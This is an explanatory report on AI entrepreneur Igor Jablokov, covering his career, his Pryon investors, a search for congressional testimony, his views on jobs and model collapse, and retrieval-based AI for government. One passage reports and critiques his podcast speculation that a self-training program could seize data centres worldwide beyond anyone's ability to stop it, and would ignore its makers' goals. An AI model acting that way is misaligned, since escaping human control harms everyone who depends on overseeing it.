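# Igor Jablokov on AI risk and government use of AI, and the search for his congressional testimony

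## Who Igor Jablokov is, and whether he has testified to Congress

Igor Jablokov, born in 1975, is a US technology entrepreneur and the founder of Pryon, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina. Pryon sells artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions using an organisation's own documents, and its customers include businesses and government agencies. Jablokov has given his views on the risks of AI, how government should use it and how far the law should restrain it. A limited search found no record of him testifying to the US Congress on these subjects, but it may have missed such testimony.

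Congressional testimony is what a witness tells a committee of Congress at a hearing, aloud or in a prepared statement, and it enters the official record. The statements found from Jablokov are interviews, remarks in profiles and letters on his company's website. They are good evidence of what he thinks, but no committee member questioned him on them, and they aren't subject to the legal penalties for false testimony.

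### From IBM to Pryon

The fullest account of Jablokov's life is Business North Carolina's *The journey, ambitions and counsel of AI pioneer Igor Jablokov*, a magazine profile from early 2025, judging by the events it mentions. He spent his first years in Greece and moved to the United States at age four. He earned a degree in computer engineering at Penn State, joined IBM in Charlotte in 1996, and earned an MBA from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte (UNC Charlotte) in 2000. He stayed at IBM for almost ten years and was a program director there, according to VentureBeat.

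According to the magazine, he worked on IBM's Watson project, the question-answering system that later won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The UNC Charlotte Cybersecurity Symposium's speaker biography, *Igor Jablokov*, says he led the team that designed "the precursor to Watson". That wording is probably safer, since he had left IBM about five years before Watson's win in 2011.

Jablokov and his brother Victor founded Yap in 2006. It turned speech into text on remote servers, an early cloud service of its kind. The company raised $6.5 million in 2008, and Amazon bought it in September 2011. In a letter on Pryon's website, Jablokov writes that Yap became the nucleus of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and that it had earlier worked in secret with Apple on a prototype of Siri. Several profiles repeat parts of this account, but none quotes anyone at Amazon or Apple in support, and it is unclear how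 much of Alexa came from Yap.

Accounts also differ on whether he went to Amazon with the company. Hypepotamus' *Enterprise AI Startup Pryon Closes $20M Series A* says he spent time there, while Business North Carolina reports that he had no interest in staying on. Both could be true if his stay was short. He then held two fellowships, the Eisenhower in 2013 and the Truman, which deals with national security, in 2014. The UNC Charlotte biography says both concerned using entrepreneurship and venture capital to address geopolitical problems, so his interest in such problems predates Pryon, which he launched in 2017.

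Jablokov ran Pryon as chief executive for at least six years. In January 2024, Pierce (2024) still introduced him in *Founders Forum* as "CEO and Founder". By early 2025 he was chairman, and the chief executive was Chris Mahl, who had joined in 2021 and served as president and chief operating officer. A later Pryon announcement also names Mahl as chief executive. The change therefore happened in 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. Jablokov's UNC Charlotte biography is only partly updated, with "Executive Chairman" in its heading and "CEO" in its first sentence.

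### Pryon's investors and JD Vance

Pryon's backers matter here because some of them have a stake in what the federal government buys, and because one is now vice president.

The company raised $4.5 million in its first round in 2018. In June 2019, when it had 20 employees, it raised another $20 million, and Pryon (2019) named the Rise of the Rest Seed Fund as the lead investor. That fund backs young companies outside the usual technology centres and belongs to Revolution, the Washington investment firm of AOL co-founder Steve Case. A further round in November 2021 brought in investors including Samuel Palmisano, a former chief executive of IBM, according to a Pryon press release.

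Pryon raised its largest sum, $100 million, in September 2023. About 80% of it came from the billionaire Thomas Tull's US Innovative Technology Fund, Jablokov told Bloomberg Law (*AI Firm Pryon Raises $100 Million Led by Billionaire Thomas Tull*, 2023). The fund has also invested in the defence companies Anduril and Shield AI. Axios' *Raleigh AI startup Pryon raises $100 million* (2023) reported that Pryon had more than 100 staff and, according to a person familiar with the deal, was valued at between $500 million and $750 million. In his letter on the round, Jablokov describes the fund's mission as "dual-use", meaning it backs companies that serve both commercial and public customers.

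JD Vance's investment in Pryon is well attested, but sources disagree about which firm he invested through. Business North Carolina reports that he invested in 2019 through Mithril Capital, investor Peter Thiel's firm. This looks like a mistake. Vance had left Mithril for Revolution in 2017, according to Fortune (2024), and a statement by Revolution (2024) lists Pryon among the investments he led there as a managing partner. Revolution's account is more credible because the firm is describing its own deal.

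Which deal Vance led is less clear. Jablokov says it was the 2019 round. But Revolution says Vance worked there for about a year and a half from 2017, which would end in mid-2019 at the latest, and Hypepotamus notes that Rise of the Rest already held a stake in Pryon before that round. In support of Jablokov's account, Axios' *J.D. Vance launches VC fund for startups beyond Silicon Valley* (2020) said in January that Vance had been managing partner of the seed fund "until recently". Pryon's blog post *When my appearance starts looking rougher, that means I am up to* (2019) also lists Vance by name among the 2019 investors, which may mean he invested personally or may be shorthand for the fund.

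Vance also sat on Pryon's board for two years before winning election to the Senate in 2022. Pryon (2023) did not list him among its directors in September 2023. Jablokov told Business North Carolina that he and Vance remain in contact.

None of these accounts connects Vance to a federal contract or decision that favoured Pryon, and an early investor's later career is weak evidence about the company. They do establish that Jablokov has a commercial interest in how agencies use AI, because Pryon competes to sell it to them. FedScoop's *Pryon AI's Andy Port on secure, scalable federal AI* reports that a Pryon account executive stressed the need for rapid adoption of AI in government. Jablokov's interest is a reason to check what he says against evidence from people who don't sell AI, but not to dismiss him, since many people who know a technology well also sell it.

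### Four ways to address Congress

People outside government give Congress their views in several ways, which leave very different records. How much an empty search shows depends on which of these the search was for.

Testifying at a hearing leaves the most records. Rule XI of the House of Representatives tells committees, as far as practicable, to require written statements from witnesses in advance and to limit the spoken part to a brief summary. Witnesses use the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2021) to state whether they are speaking personally or for an organisation, and which one. The House's *False Statements Certification* (2019) warns that knowingly giving a committee false material information is a crime, and it tells non-governmental witnesses to attach a biography. The certification also goes into the hearing record.

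The House Oversight Committee's page for a 5 June 2025 hearing on federal use of AI, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, lists each of the five witnesses with a link to a document. One witness, Linda Miller, co-founded a company that sells fraud-detection AI to government agencies, and *Testimony of Linda Miller* (Miller, 2025) opens with that role. Testimony by Jablokov would probably look much the same. A printed volume may follow months later. One such volume from the U.S. House of Representatives contains prepared statements, witnesses' answers to questions that members sent afterwards, and a list of the documents that others submitted.

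That last list includes statements for the record, which are written submissions that a committee accepts from people who do not appear as witnesses. Two members of the research institute Data & Society sent one for the June 2025 hearing, and *Our Statement to the House Oversight Committee* (Marwick and Chen) summarises it on the institute's site. The committee's chairman submitted another, which is on Congress's website as *Statement for the Record* (Comer, 2025). These submissions are public but easy to miss, because the author's name is often absent from the witness list and the hearing's main page.

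Roundtables are less formal. Members of Congress invite several people to a discussion, and the only public record may be an announcement, a video and press coverage. Some organisers keep better records. In autumn 2023 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts to complement committee hearings, and its final report listed the attendees and linked to their written statements. Someone who took part in such a forum could fairly claim to have advised the Senate on AI, but taking part would not count as testifying at a committee hearing.

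Private briefings can leave no public record. The public learned of a closed-door session on AI dangers that Senator Bernie Sanders planned for September 2026 because journalists found out about it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed the reported names of the speakers, including Geoffrey Hinton. Companies brief lawmakers too, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* treats Congress's reliance on industry briefings as a problem to fix. Jablokov may have given such briefings, but a search of public records would be unlikely to show whether he had.

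### What the search covered

People tend to list congressional testimony among their honours, so profiles of Jablokov were one place to look. The Potomac Institute's *Igor Jablokov* has many paragraphs on his work for national security organisations but mentions no testimony. Neither do the UNC Charlotte biography, the Aspen Security Forum's *Igor Jablokov* or the long Business North Carolina piece. These profiles mention his mentoring at a start-up programme and, in two cases, a local chapter of a youth leadership network that he founded. Testimony would have been a more obvious thing to include. However, the biographies share a good deal of wording and probably come from one original, so they are weaker evidence than four independent sources would be.

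The Potomac Institute lists one official advisory role for Jablokov, a seat on the North Carolina AI Leadership Council, which advises the governor and state agencies on AI strategy, policy and training.

The search also took in the witnesses at hearings close to his subjects:

- In June 2023 the House Science Committee held a hearing on AI and the national interest. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists the heads of the RAND Corporation and the AI company Hugging Face, an investor from Lux Capital, and the researchers Rumman Chowdhury and Dewey Murdick.
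- On 19 September 2023 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023) heard three witnesses, Gregory Allen, Jeff Alstott and Dewey Murdick, all from research organisations.
- The June 2025 House Oversight hearing heard Yll Bajraktari, Bhavin Shah, Linda Miller, Adam Thierer and Bruce Schneier. Shah ran Moveworks and Miller came from TrackLight, so the committee did want to hear from technology companies. Pryon was not one of them.

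Jablokov is not among the people named for any of the three hearings. Congress has held many more hearings on AI, so his absence from these three is only weak evidence about whether he testified at another.

A House roundtable on 16 April 2026 deserves a closer look, because its subjects were near to his and its list of participants has a gap. Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held it under the title "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The official notice, the Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), names six participants:

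- Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank
- Chris Mattmann of the University of California, Los Angeles
- Charles Crain of the National Association of Manufacturers
- Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network
- Jahmy Hindman of the tractor maker John Deere
- Lukas Czinger of Divergent Technologies

Newsday carried a press report of the event, which the Office of Rep. Dave Min reproduces on the congressman's website as *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The report does not name Jablokov either, but it quotes Spencer Overton, a George Washington University law professor who is not listed in the notice. The notice is therefore incomplete, which makes Jablokov's absence from it weaker evidence that he did not take part. The event was open to the public and livestreamed, so a recording would be a better check.

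During the discussion, Representative James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive government data into AI chatbots, a concern that companies like Pryon aim to address. Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Atkinson did not think AI would kill people, but wanted substantial federal funding for safety research. These lawmakers were responding to other people. Jablokov has no testimony on record, so there are no committee questions to him or reactions from lawmakers to report.

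Several sources that might contain a record of testimony remain unchecked. The most promising is the witness list for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, held on 14 September 2023, because government purchasing of AI is the subject closest to Jablokov's business. The next most promising is the attendee list of the Insight Forums. The search also left out the list of people who spoke to the House's AI task force, federal lobbying filings, and the records of the North Carolina legislature, where an appearance would be state rather than congressional testimony.

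## Jablokov on the risks of AI and its effect on work

In June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, Jablokov told the news site Semafor that the fear of mass job replacement was "nonsense". He worried instead that companies may not own what AI makes for them, that AI-generated text would fill the web and spoil later models, and that a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply of AI chips. He didn't mention AI escaping human control, a subject that came up in a 2025 podcast.

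### Jobs

Jablokov said big companies want to increase their revenue and earnings tenfold. He argued that the world's population can't grow from 8 billion to 80 billion to supply the labour, so each person will have to do ten times the work with AI's help. He also expected new jobs to appear around AI, as they had around mobile phones, cloud computing and social media.

He has repeated this view since, in stronger and weaker forms. Pryon's *Three key takeaways*, a blog post that seems to date from late 2023, summarises his position as "AI will augment people, not replace them". It adds that companies that tried to replace staff with AI had "middling to disastrous results", but names none of them. In an interview that Alec excerpted in *The Opera of AI* around February 2025, Jablokov said that AI of this kind "doesn't put anyone out of work". That same month, on the podcast The Deep View: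 Conversations, he predicted only that fewer people would lose their jobs than everybody had feared. He thinks the lawyers and doctors at risk are those who don't learn to use AI.

The tenfold argument holds only if demand grows as fast as productivity. The number of workers a firm needs is its output divided by the output of each worker. If both rise tenfold, the firm keeps the same number of people. If each worker produces ten times as much but the firm sells only twice as much, it needs only a fifth as many. Most companies won't grow tenfold, even if they want to. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) makes the more general point that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how much demand for the product responds.

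So far the layoff figures mostly support Jablokov's view. US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, or 1% of payrolls, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, and by early November the four-week average of new unemployment claims was at a record low. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. That is about 5,000 a month, equal to roughly 0.3% of September's layoffs.

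Goldman's count is a poor measure of AI's whole effect because it includes only cuts where a company named AI as the reason. It misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and it may include layoffs that had other causes. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that some companies may be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment, or because they overhired during the pandemic.

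The latest month looks worse for Jablokov. Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, the monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Companies attributed 20,992 of them to AI, up from 1,265 in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. Consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too, Andy Challenger of the firm said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But the monthly numbers vary a lot, and announced cuts from all causes were 41% lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier.

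### Young workers and hiring

The better evidence against Jablokov concerns people whom companies never hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. So employment in the exposed occupations fell about 19% relative to the rest, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

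This gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, which is one reason it barely shows in the layoff figures. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work. Jablokov's distinction between replacing and augmenting people therefore seems to matter, but both are happening.

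It isn't clear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. SIEPR points to research showing that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after US interest rates started rising in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes another possibility, that a broad hiring slowdown hits people at the start of their careers with or without AI. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against these explanations.

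Evidence from outside this dataset is just as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. Another study it cites found that writers' monthly earnings on one online freelance platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, while a separate study found a 24% rise in demand for machine-learning programming.

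None of this fits Jablokov's idea that the losers will be people who fail to learn the tools. There is little reason to think 23-year-olds are worse at using AI than their managers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at knowledge someone has already written down, which is much of what a new graduate offers, and weaker at what people learn through experience. Older workers are also at risk. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that among people who lose their jobs to AI, those aged 35 and over are hurt most.

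The evidence supports smaller productivity gains than Jablokov claims. In one call-centre study that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant helped workers resolve 15% more issues per hour overall. Novices and less-skilled workers resolved 30% more, while the most skilled saw no gain. In another study, programmers finished a task 56% faster with an AI coding tool. Some of these experiments used tools from 2023 or earlier and probably understate what current ones can do, but tenfold gains across a workforce are a long way off. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, about 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) also finds little evidence of workplace gains.

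Goldman economists expect displacement to have a larger effect after 2027, Lichtenberg reports, and one of them estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs to AI over the whole transition. They reason that firms automate fastest in recessions, as they did with clerical and machine-operating jobs in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. The United States hasn't had a recession since capable AI arrived, so Jablokov's prediction hasn't yet been tested in one.

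### The comparison with an actor

Jablokov's other reason for calling job replacement nonsense was that AI only imitates people. He told Semafor that it mimics human work as an actor mimics a doctor, a lawyer or a journalist, and that nobody was making anything "conscious or self-reflective". The comparison suggests that AI can sound like an expert without having an expert's skill, which was a fair description of many chatbot answers in mid-2023.

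The claim no longer holds as a description of what AI can do. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Claude had no existing proof to imitate, and a computer checked every step of the new one. Models may learn by imitating human text, but that evidently doesn't confine them to work people have already done.

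The proof doesn't settle whether AI is conscious, because its correctness doesn't depend on what its author experiences. Jablokov could still be right on that point. But consciousness has little to do with jobs. Power looms put weavers out of work without being conscious, and an employer deciding whether to replace a translator will care about the quality and price of the translation. Success in mathematics doesn't show that AI will replace most workers, since a typical job also involves dealing with people, taking responsibility and working with incomplete information.

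Jablokov's own language had changed by 2025. On the podcast he said that a person needs more than two decades of care and education before a first job, while a "synthetic AI being" with the same "firepower" could be ready in moments. He imagined everyone having one digital twin at first and eventually perhaps a million. This is a much bigger claim than the comparison with an actor, and it is harder to reconcile with his confidence about jobs. If a company can create a capable worker in moments, he needs to explain why it would keep hiring people. He answers that people remain at the core of creativity and imagination. That may be true, but creativity and imagination are only part of what most people do at work.

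### Who owns what AI produces

When Semafor's interviewer suggested that companies would find cheap machines irresistible, Jablokov replied that companies would have no copyright in the AI's output, because the AI counted as having been "worked for hire", and so couldn't "put it in production". He agreed that a studio filming a script written by ChatGPT would have no claim against pirated copies, but noted that he wasn't a lawyer.

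He was right about the central rule, that US copyright protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, when it refused copyright for an image whose owner named an AI system as its sole author. The court also rejected the owner's argument that the image was a work made for hire, a category that gives an employer the copyright in an employee's work. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing prompts is generally not enough to make someone an author, at least with the tools then available. However, a person can hold copyright in the parts they write themselves, their changes to AI output, and a creative selection or arrangement of it.

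The practical consequences are milder than Jablokov suggested. A company without copyright in a text can still publish it, sell it or build a product on it, but it can't use copyright to stop others from copying the AI-written parts. The studio in the example would probably still have a claim against pirates, because a film also contains acting, direction and camera work by people. A business that uses AI to answer customers or summarise contracts rarely needs to own the wording. So copyright gives publishers and film studios a reason to keep people involved, but it does little to protect jobs elsewhere.

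In a later blog post, Pryon was more cautious than Jablokov, calling the copyright status of AI output "unclear." It also warned that generated code may reproduce code someone else wrote. A company could then face a claim from that person, which is a more serious risk than being unable to stop imitators.

### AI-generated text and model collapse

Jablokov compared AI models that learn from AI text to cows that catch mad cow disease by eating the remains of other cows. He told Semafor that the web as people knew it "ended in 2022", because until then people had written nearly everything on it. He predicted that most of the web would be "AI-generated vomit" by the end of the decade, and that training on it would give future models "tumors and cancers".

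Researchers call this model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It happens because a model's output is a sample of what the model learned. Rare words, facts and styles turn up less often in the sample than in the original data, and some don't turn up at all. The next model can't learn the missing ones from that sample, and its own mistakes pass to the model after it.

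The best-known experiment is by Shumailov and colleagues, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

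Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), studied what happens if developers add generated text to their existing human text instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of training rounds. When the data accumulated, the error never rose above about 1.65 times its first-round level, however many rounds followed. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

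Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since they keep their old datasets. They can also filter generated material, for example by keeping only code that runs or mathematical answers that a program can check. Jablokov identified a real danger, but he assumed that developers would do nothing about it. Models have improved a lot since 2023 even though there is far more AI text online. His forecast that such text will be the majority by 2030 could still come true without harming models much, though it would be worse for readers who want something written by a person.

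### Chips from Taiwan

Asked what else kept him up at night, Jablokov said that all of AI runs on accelerators, the chips that do its calculations, "born in this one place", meaning Taiwan. He compared Taiwan to a snow globe that a bully is trying to grab, evidently thinking of China, which claims the island. The globe would probably break, whoever won. His point was that an invader couldn't count on capturing a working chip industry, and everyone else would lose it too.

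"All" was an exaggeration even in 2023, because the Chinese company Huawei had AI chips made on the mainland. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly all the leading ones, including those that Nvidia designs. TSMC's first factory in Arizona started making advanced chips in volume around the end of 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. At that point, chips from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory.

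A war or blockade would therefore still do great damage, though the United States would keep more capacity than it had in 2023. Of the dangers Jablokov named to Semafor, this one has held up best and has the least to do with how AI itself behaves.

### Artificial general intelligence and extinction

Jablokov said much more about AI's long-term future in The Deep View's *The five taboos that Silicon Valley broke* (2025), the podcast episode already mentioned. He recorded it on Valentine's Day, and it came out on 25 March. The title refers to a list of things that he believes AI developers once refused to do:

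- turning a non-profit into a profit-making company
- copying the web without regard to copyright
- releasing systems that say things that aren't true
- letting human reviewers, often in offshore contact centres, see what users type
- talking up AI until people treat it as divine, while recommending it for mental-health support

He considers the last the most harmful and links it to suicides among adults and teenagers. He calls the false statements an "alignment problem", but that term usually refers to the wider difficulty of making an AI system do what its designers intend. These statements are usually called hallucinations, which are fluent statements by a language model that are false or have no support in its sources. He also blames the loss of privacy on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings. That method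 doesn't require anyone to read customers' private chats, although a company may choose to use them, so his complaint is really about how companies handle data.

The host, Ian Krietzberg, asked how today's systems might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. Jablokov doubted that the big companies would build it. He thought it was more likely to come from "some lonely person in a little garage", who would release a very small program that trained itself and grew like a single-celled organism. He said it would take over data centres around the world regardless of borders or encryption, and "you're not going to be able to stop it".

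He supported this with comparisons to biology, where life has humble origins, but didn't explain how such a program would learn so much from so little. Events since then count against his prediction. The Riemann proof came from one of the best-funded AI companies, and Lichtenberg cites Goldman figures that global investment in AI will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. Jablokov accepted that buying huge numbers of chips makes sense in the short and medium term, so his long-term prediction could still come true. He also has an interest in believing that size won't be decisive, because he founded a company much smaller than OpenAI or Google.

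Jablokov expected an all-knowing AI to ignore its makers' commercial goals. He said companies were trying to create "synthetic slaves" to sell more advertising and products, but an all-knowing AI would care about exploration, imagination and asking why. It would still need electricity, he said, and might find its own supply. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction often start from a similar picture, of an AI that no one can stop and that needs resources people also need. Jablokov didn't discuss what would happen if the AI's needs conflicted with ours.

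Krietzberg then asked Jablokov directly about the dispute between people who fear that AI threatens humanity's existence and those who would rather focus on present harms such as bias and surveillance. Jablokov answered with the story of his career, from his first computer to JD Vance's investment in Pryon. He ended by urging technology companies to export values along with their products and to pay creators fairly. He never said whether he thinks AI could cause human extinction, or how likely that might be.

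## How Jablokov thinks government should use AI

Jablokov has been much clearer about how agencies should use AI than about whether AI could cause human extinction. He thinks an official should be able to trace an AI answer to an approved document before acting on it, and that people should make the final decision. He also thinks a system should get more authority only after it has done well with less. Pryon sells systems designed to work this way.

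The Potomac Institute profile gives the fullest version of this position, though in the institute's words rather than Jablokov's. It stresses what is often called source lineage, a traceable link from each part of an AI answer to the document it came from.

The best argument for the position is accountability. If a benefits officer turns down a claim and the claimant appeals, the officer has to cite the rule applied, such as section 4 of a manual that anyone can look up, rather than say "the AI told me." Checking a passage usually takes less time than finding it, so the agency still saves most of the time it would have spent searching. The officer doesn't need to know how the model works or trust it much. Giving a system more authority as its record improves is also how agencies treat new staff.

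All this depends on people checking the citations. If 99 answers out of 100 are right, most users will eventually stop opening them, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A system is given more authority because of its good record, but that record also makes its users less careful. Jablokov doesn't seem to have addressed this.

Jablokov thinks an agency should start with a trivial, unclassified use of AI. On a July 2025 panel, transcribed in Aspen Security Forum's *Building the Arsenal of Innovation* (2025), the moderator asked what changes he would urge on the US defence secretary. Jablokov said he would begin with a system that answers questions like "What's today's special soup in the mess hall?" He argued that an agency that started with Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films, would spend five years writing requirements, and the product would be obsolete on delivery.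 A trivial system would produce data at once, and a junior user might find an important use for it that nobody planned. Once officials trusted it, they could move it to more sensitive work.

This is sensible advice for finding out whether people will use a system and whether it stays online, but it is less useful for judging whether the system is ready for harder work. A question about a soup menu has one right answer in one short document, while a question about military plans may draw on hundreds of conflicting documents. An agency would need to test the system again at each level, on questions typical of that level.

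### Retrieval-augmented generation, with an invented example

Pryon's products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and a language model then answers from them. Jablokov told Krietzberg that other companies build all the information into the model, whereas Pryon uses the model only for language and takes the answer from the customer's own documents.

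He also said Pryon "practically invented" the method. Patrick Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, published and named it in a 2020 paper. Robbie Allen, another North Carolina technology entrepreneur, told Business North Carolina that he remembers Jablokov describing the basic concept in Pryon's early days. Jablokov may well have had the idea independently.

In an invented example of the method, a procurement officer wants to buy laboratory equipment for $30,000 and asks the agency's system for the amount above which she needs three quotes. The archive holds a 2019 purchasing manual that sets the threshold at $25,000 and a 2025 amendment that raises it to $40,000. The right answer is $40,000, so she doesn't need three quotes.

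1. The system takes in the documents. It turns each file into text, including scans, and records the title, the date and who may read it. If it misreads a figure or finds no date, every later step inherits the mistake.
2. It splits the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and indexes them. For the index, a model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
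3. It converts the officer's question into an embedding $q$ and compares it with each passage $p$. A common measure is cosine similarity, $\frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$, which is close to 1 when the meanings are close. The manual might score 0.86 and the amendment 0.84, because the two sentences are nearly identical apart from the figure. The formula contains nothing about which rule is in force.
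4. It removes passages that the officer has no right to read. Many systems do this before the search.
5. It gives the question and the best remaining passages to a language model, with an instruction to answer only from them.
6. It attaches a link from each statement to the passage behind it. Pryon's *AI in Defense and Intelligence* advertises citations for every sentence.

Jablokov stresses the fourth step. In SiliconANGLE's *The historical roots, present challenges and future possibilities of AI* (2023), he said Pryon's system keeps a document's existing access controls when it ingests the document. He gave Krietzberg the example of someone asking how many ice cream cones "we" sold when it was 73 degrees out. The answer depends on whether a store manager or the chief executive is asking, and on what each of them may see.

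Retrieval deals well with some errors and hardly at all with others:

| Error | In the example | Does retrieval help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers from memory | It gives another agency's threshold | Yes, usually |
| The model invents a source | It cites a regulation that doesn't exist | Yes, if software checks that each link leads to a real file |
| The source is out of date | It answers $25,000 and cites the 2019 manual | No, unless the system knows the manual has been replaced |
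| The search misses a passage | It never finds the amendment | No |
| Access rights hide a passage | Only the agency's lawyers can open the amendment | No, this error comes from the safeguard |
| The citation doesn't support the answer | It links to the amendment but states the old figure | Partly, because the officer can notice |

The outdated rule is probably the most dangerous of these, because an officer who opens the citation finds a genuine manual that matches the system's answer. Source lineage shows where an answer came from, but not whether the source still applies. Here the officer would only waste time collecting two unnecessary quotes, but if the agency had lowered the threshold, she could break the rules while holding a citation that appears to show she followed them.

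In October 2025 the US government raised the limit for its simplest purchases, which need no competing quotes, from $10,000 to $15,000. Handbooks printed before then now give the wrong limit. Pryon's *AI for Defense* describes much of the information in federal systems as "duplicative or outdated". The remedy is mostly clerical. Someone has to mark old documents as replaced or remove them from the archive.

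How the answer is presented matters too. Pryon's *DoD Streamlines Information Delivery for Military and Civilians* describes a Defense Department chatbot that can either write a smooth summary or show the two best answers copied straight from the documents. In the example, the second option would probably show the officer both thresholds, so she would see at once that something had changed.

### How often these systems are wrong

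Jablokov told SiliconANGLE that keeping an organisation's content separate from the model avoids hallucinations. Tests of similar products show that retrieval makes hallucinations less common but doesn't eliminate them.

Lawyers' research tools are a good comparison because they also answer from a controlled collection of rules. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial tools that use retrieval, and GPT-4, a general model, without retrieval, on 202 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. In a real example of the procurement officer's problem, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022.

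The researchers included trick questions with false premises, so a typical user would probably see fewer errors. They also ran the tests in 2024, and today's models are much better. A better model is more likely to detect that one of two passages is newer, but it can't detect an amendment that the search didn't return.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Schwarcz, Manning, Barry and colleagues, reports more favourable results. In the trial, 127 law students did six legal tasks with a retrieval-based tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with no AI. Students using Vincent AI worked faster, and their work contained about as many hallucinations as that of students without AI. Students using o1-preview, which had no legal database to search, produced more hallucinations. The trial's setup is closer to what Jablokov recommends, because a person was responsible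 for the final text. But the students knew they were in an experiment, and a busy official may check less carefully.

Citations are less reliable when a system searches the open web. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems, some of them due to outdated information, in 20%. Citations should be more reliable when a system searches only an archive that an agency has approved, which supports Jablokov's preference for a closed collection.

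Pryon's figures are hard to assess. In *An AI Knowledge Platform*, a 2023 interview in Leaders, Jablokov claimed more than 90% accuracy on the first day but didn't describe the test. Pryon reports that the Defense Department chatbot answers over 1,000 questions a month and saves about 2,000 hours a year. The estimate of hours saved is based on every answer saving ten minutes, which Pryon didn't measure. At 90% accuracy, the chatbot would give about 100 wrong answers a month, and the time people lost to them would have to be subtracted from the hours saved.

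### Accuracy, scale, security and speed

According to the Potomac Institute, Jablokov judges AI systems by four requirements, accuracy, scale, security and speed. He has named the same four in interviews since at least 2023. The institute doesn't define them, but Pryon does:

- Accuracy means interpreting documents correctly and giving relevant, correct and complete answers.
- Scale means taking in millions of pages continuously, in many formats, without becoming slower or less accurate.
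- Security means resisting breaches and unauthorised access, and being able to run on an agency's own servers or on a network with no outside connection.
- Speed means both a quick installation and answers within milliseconds.

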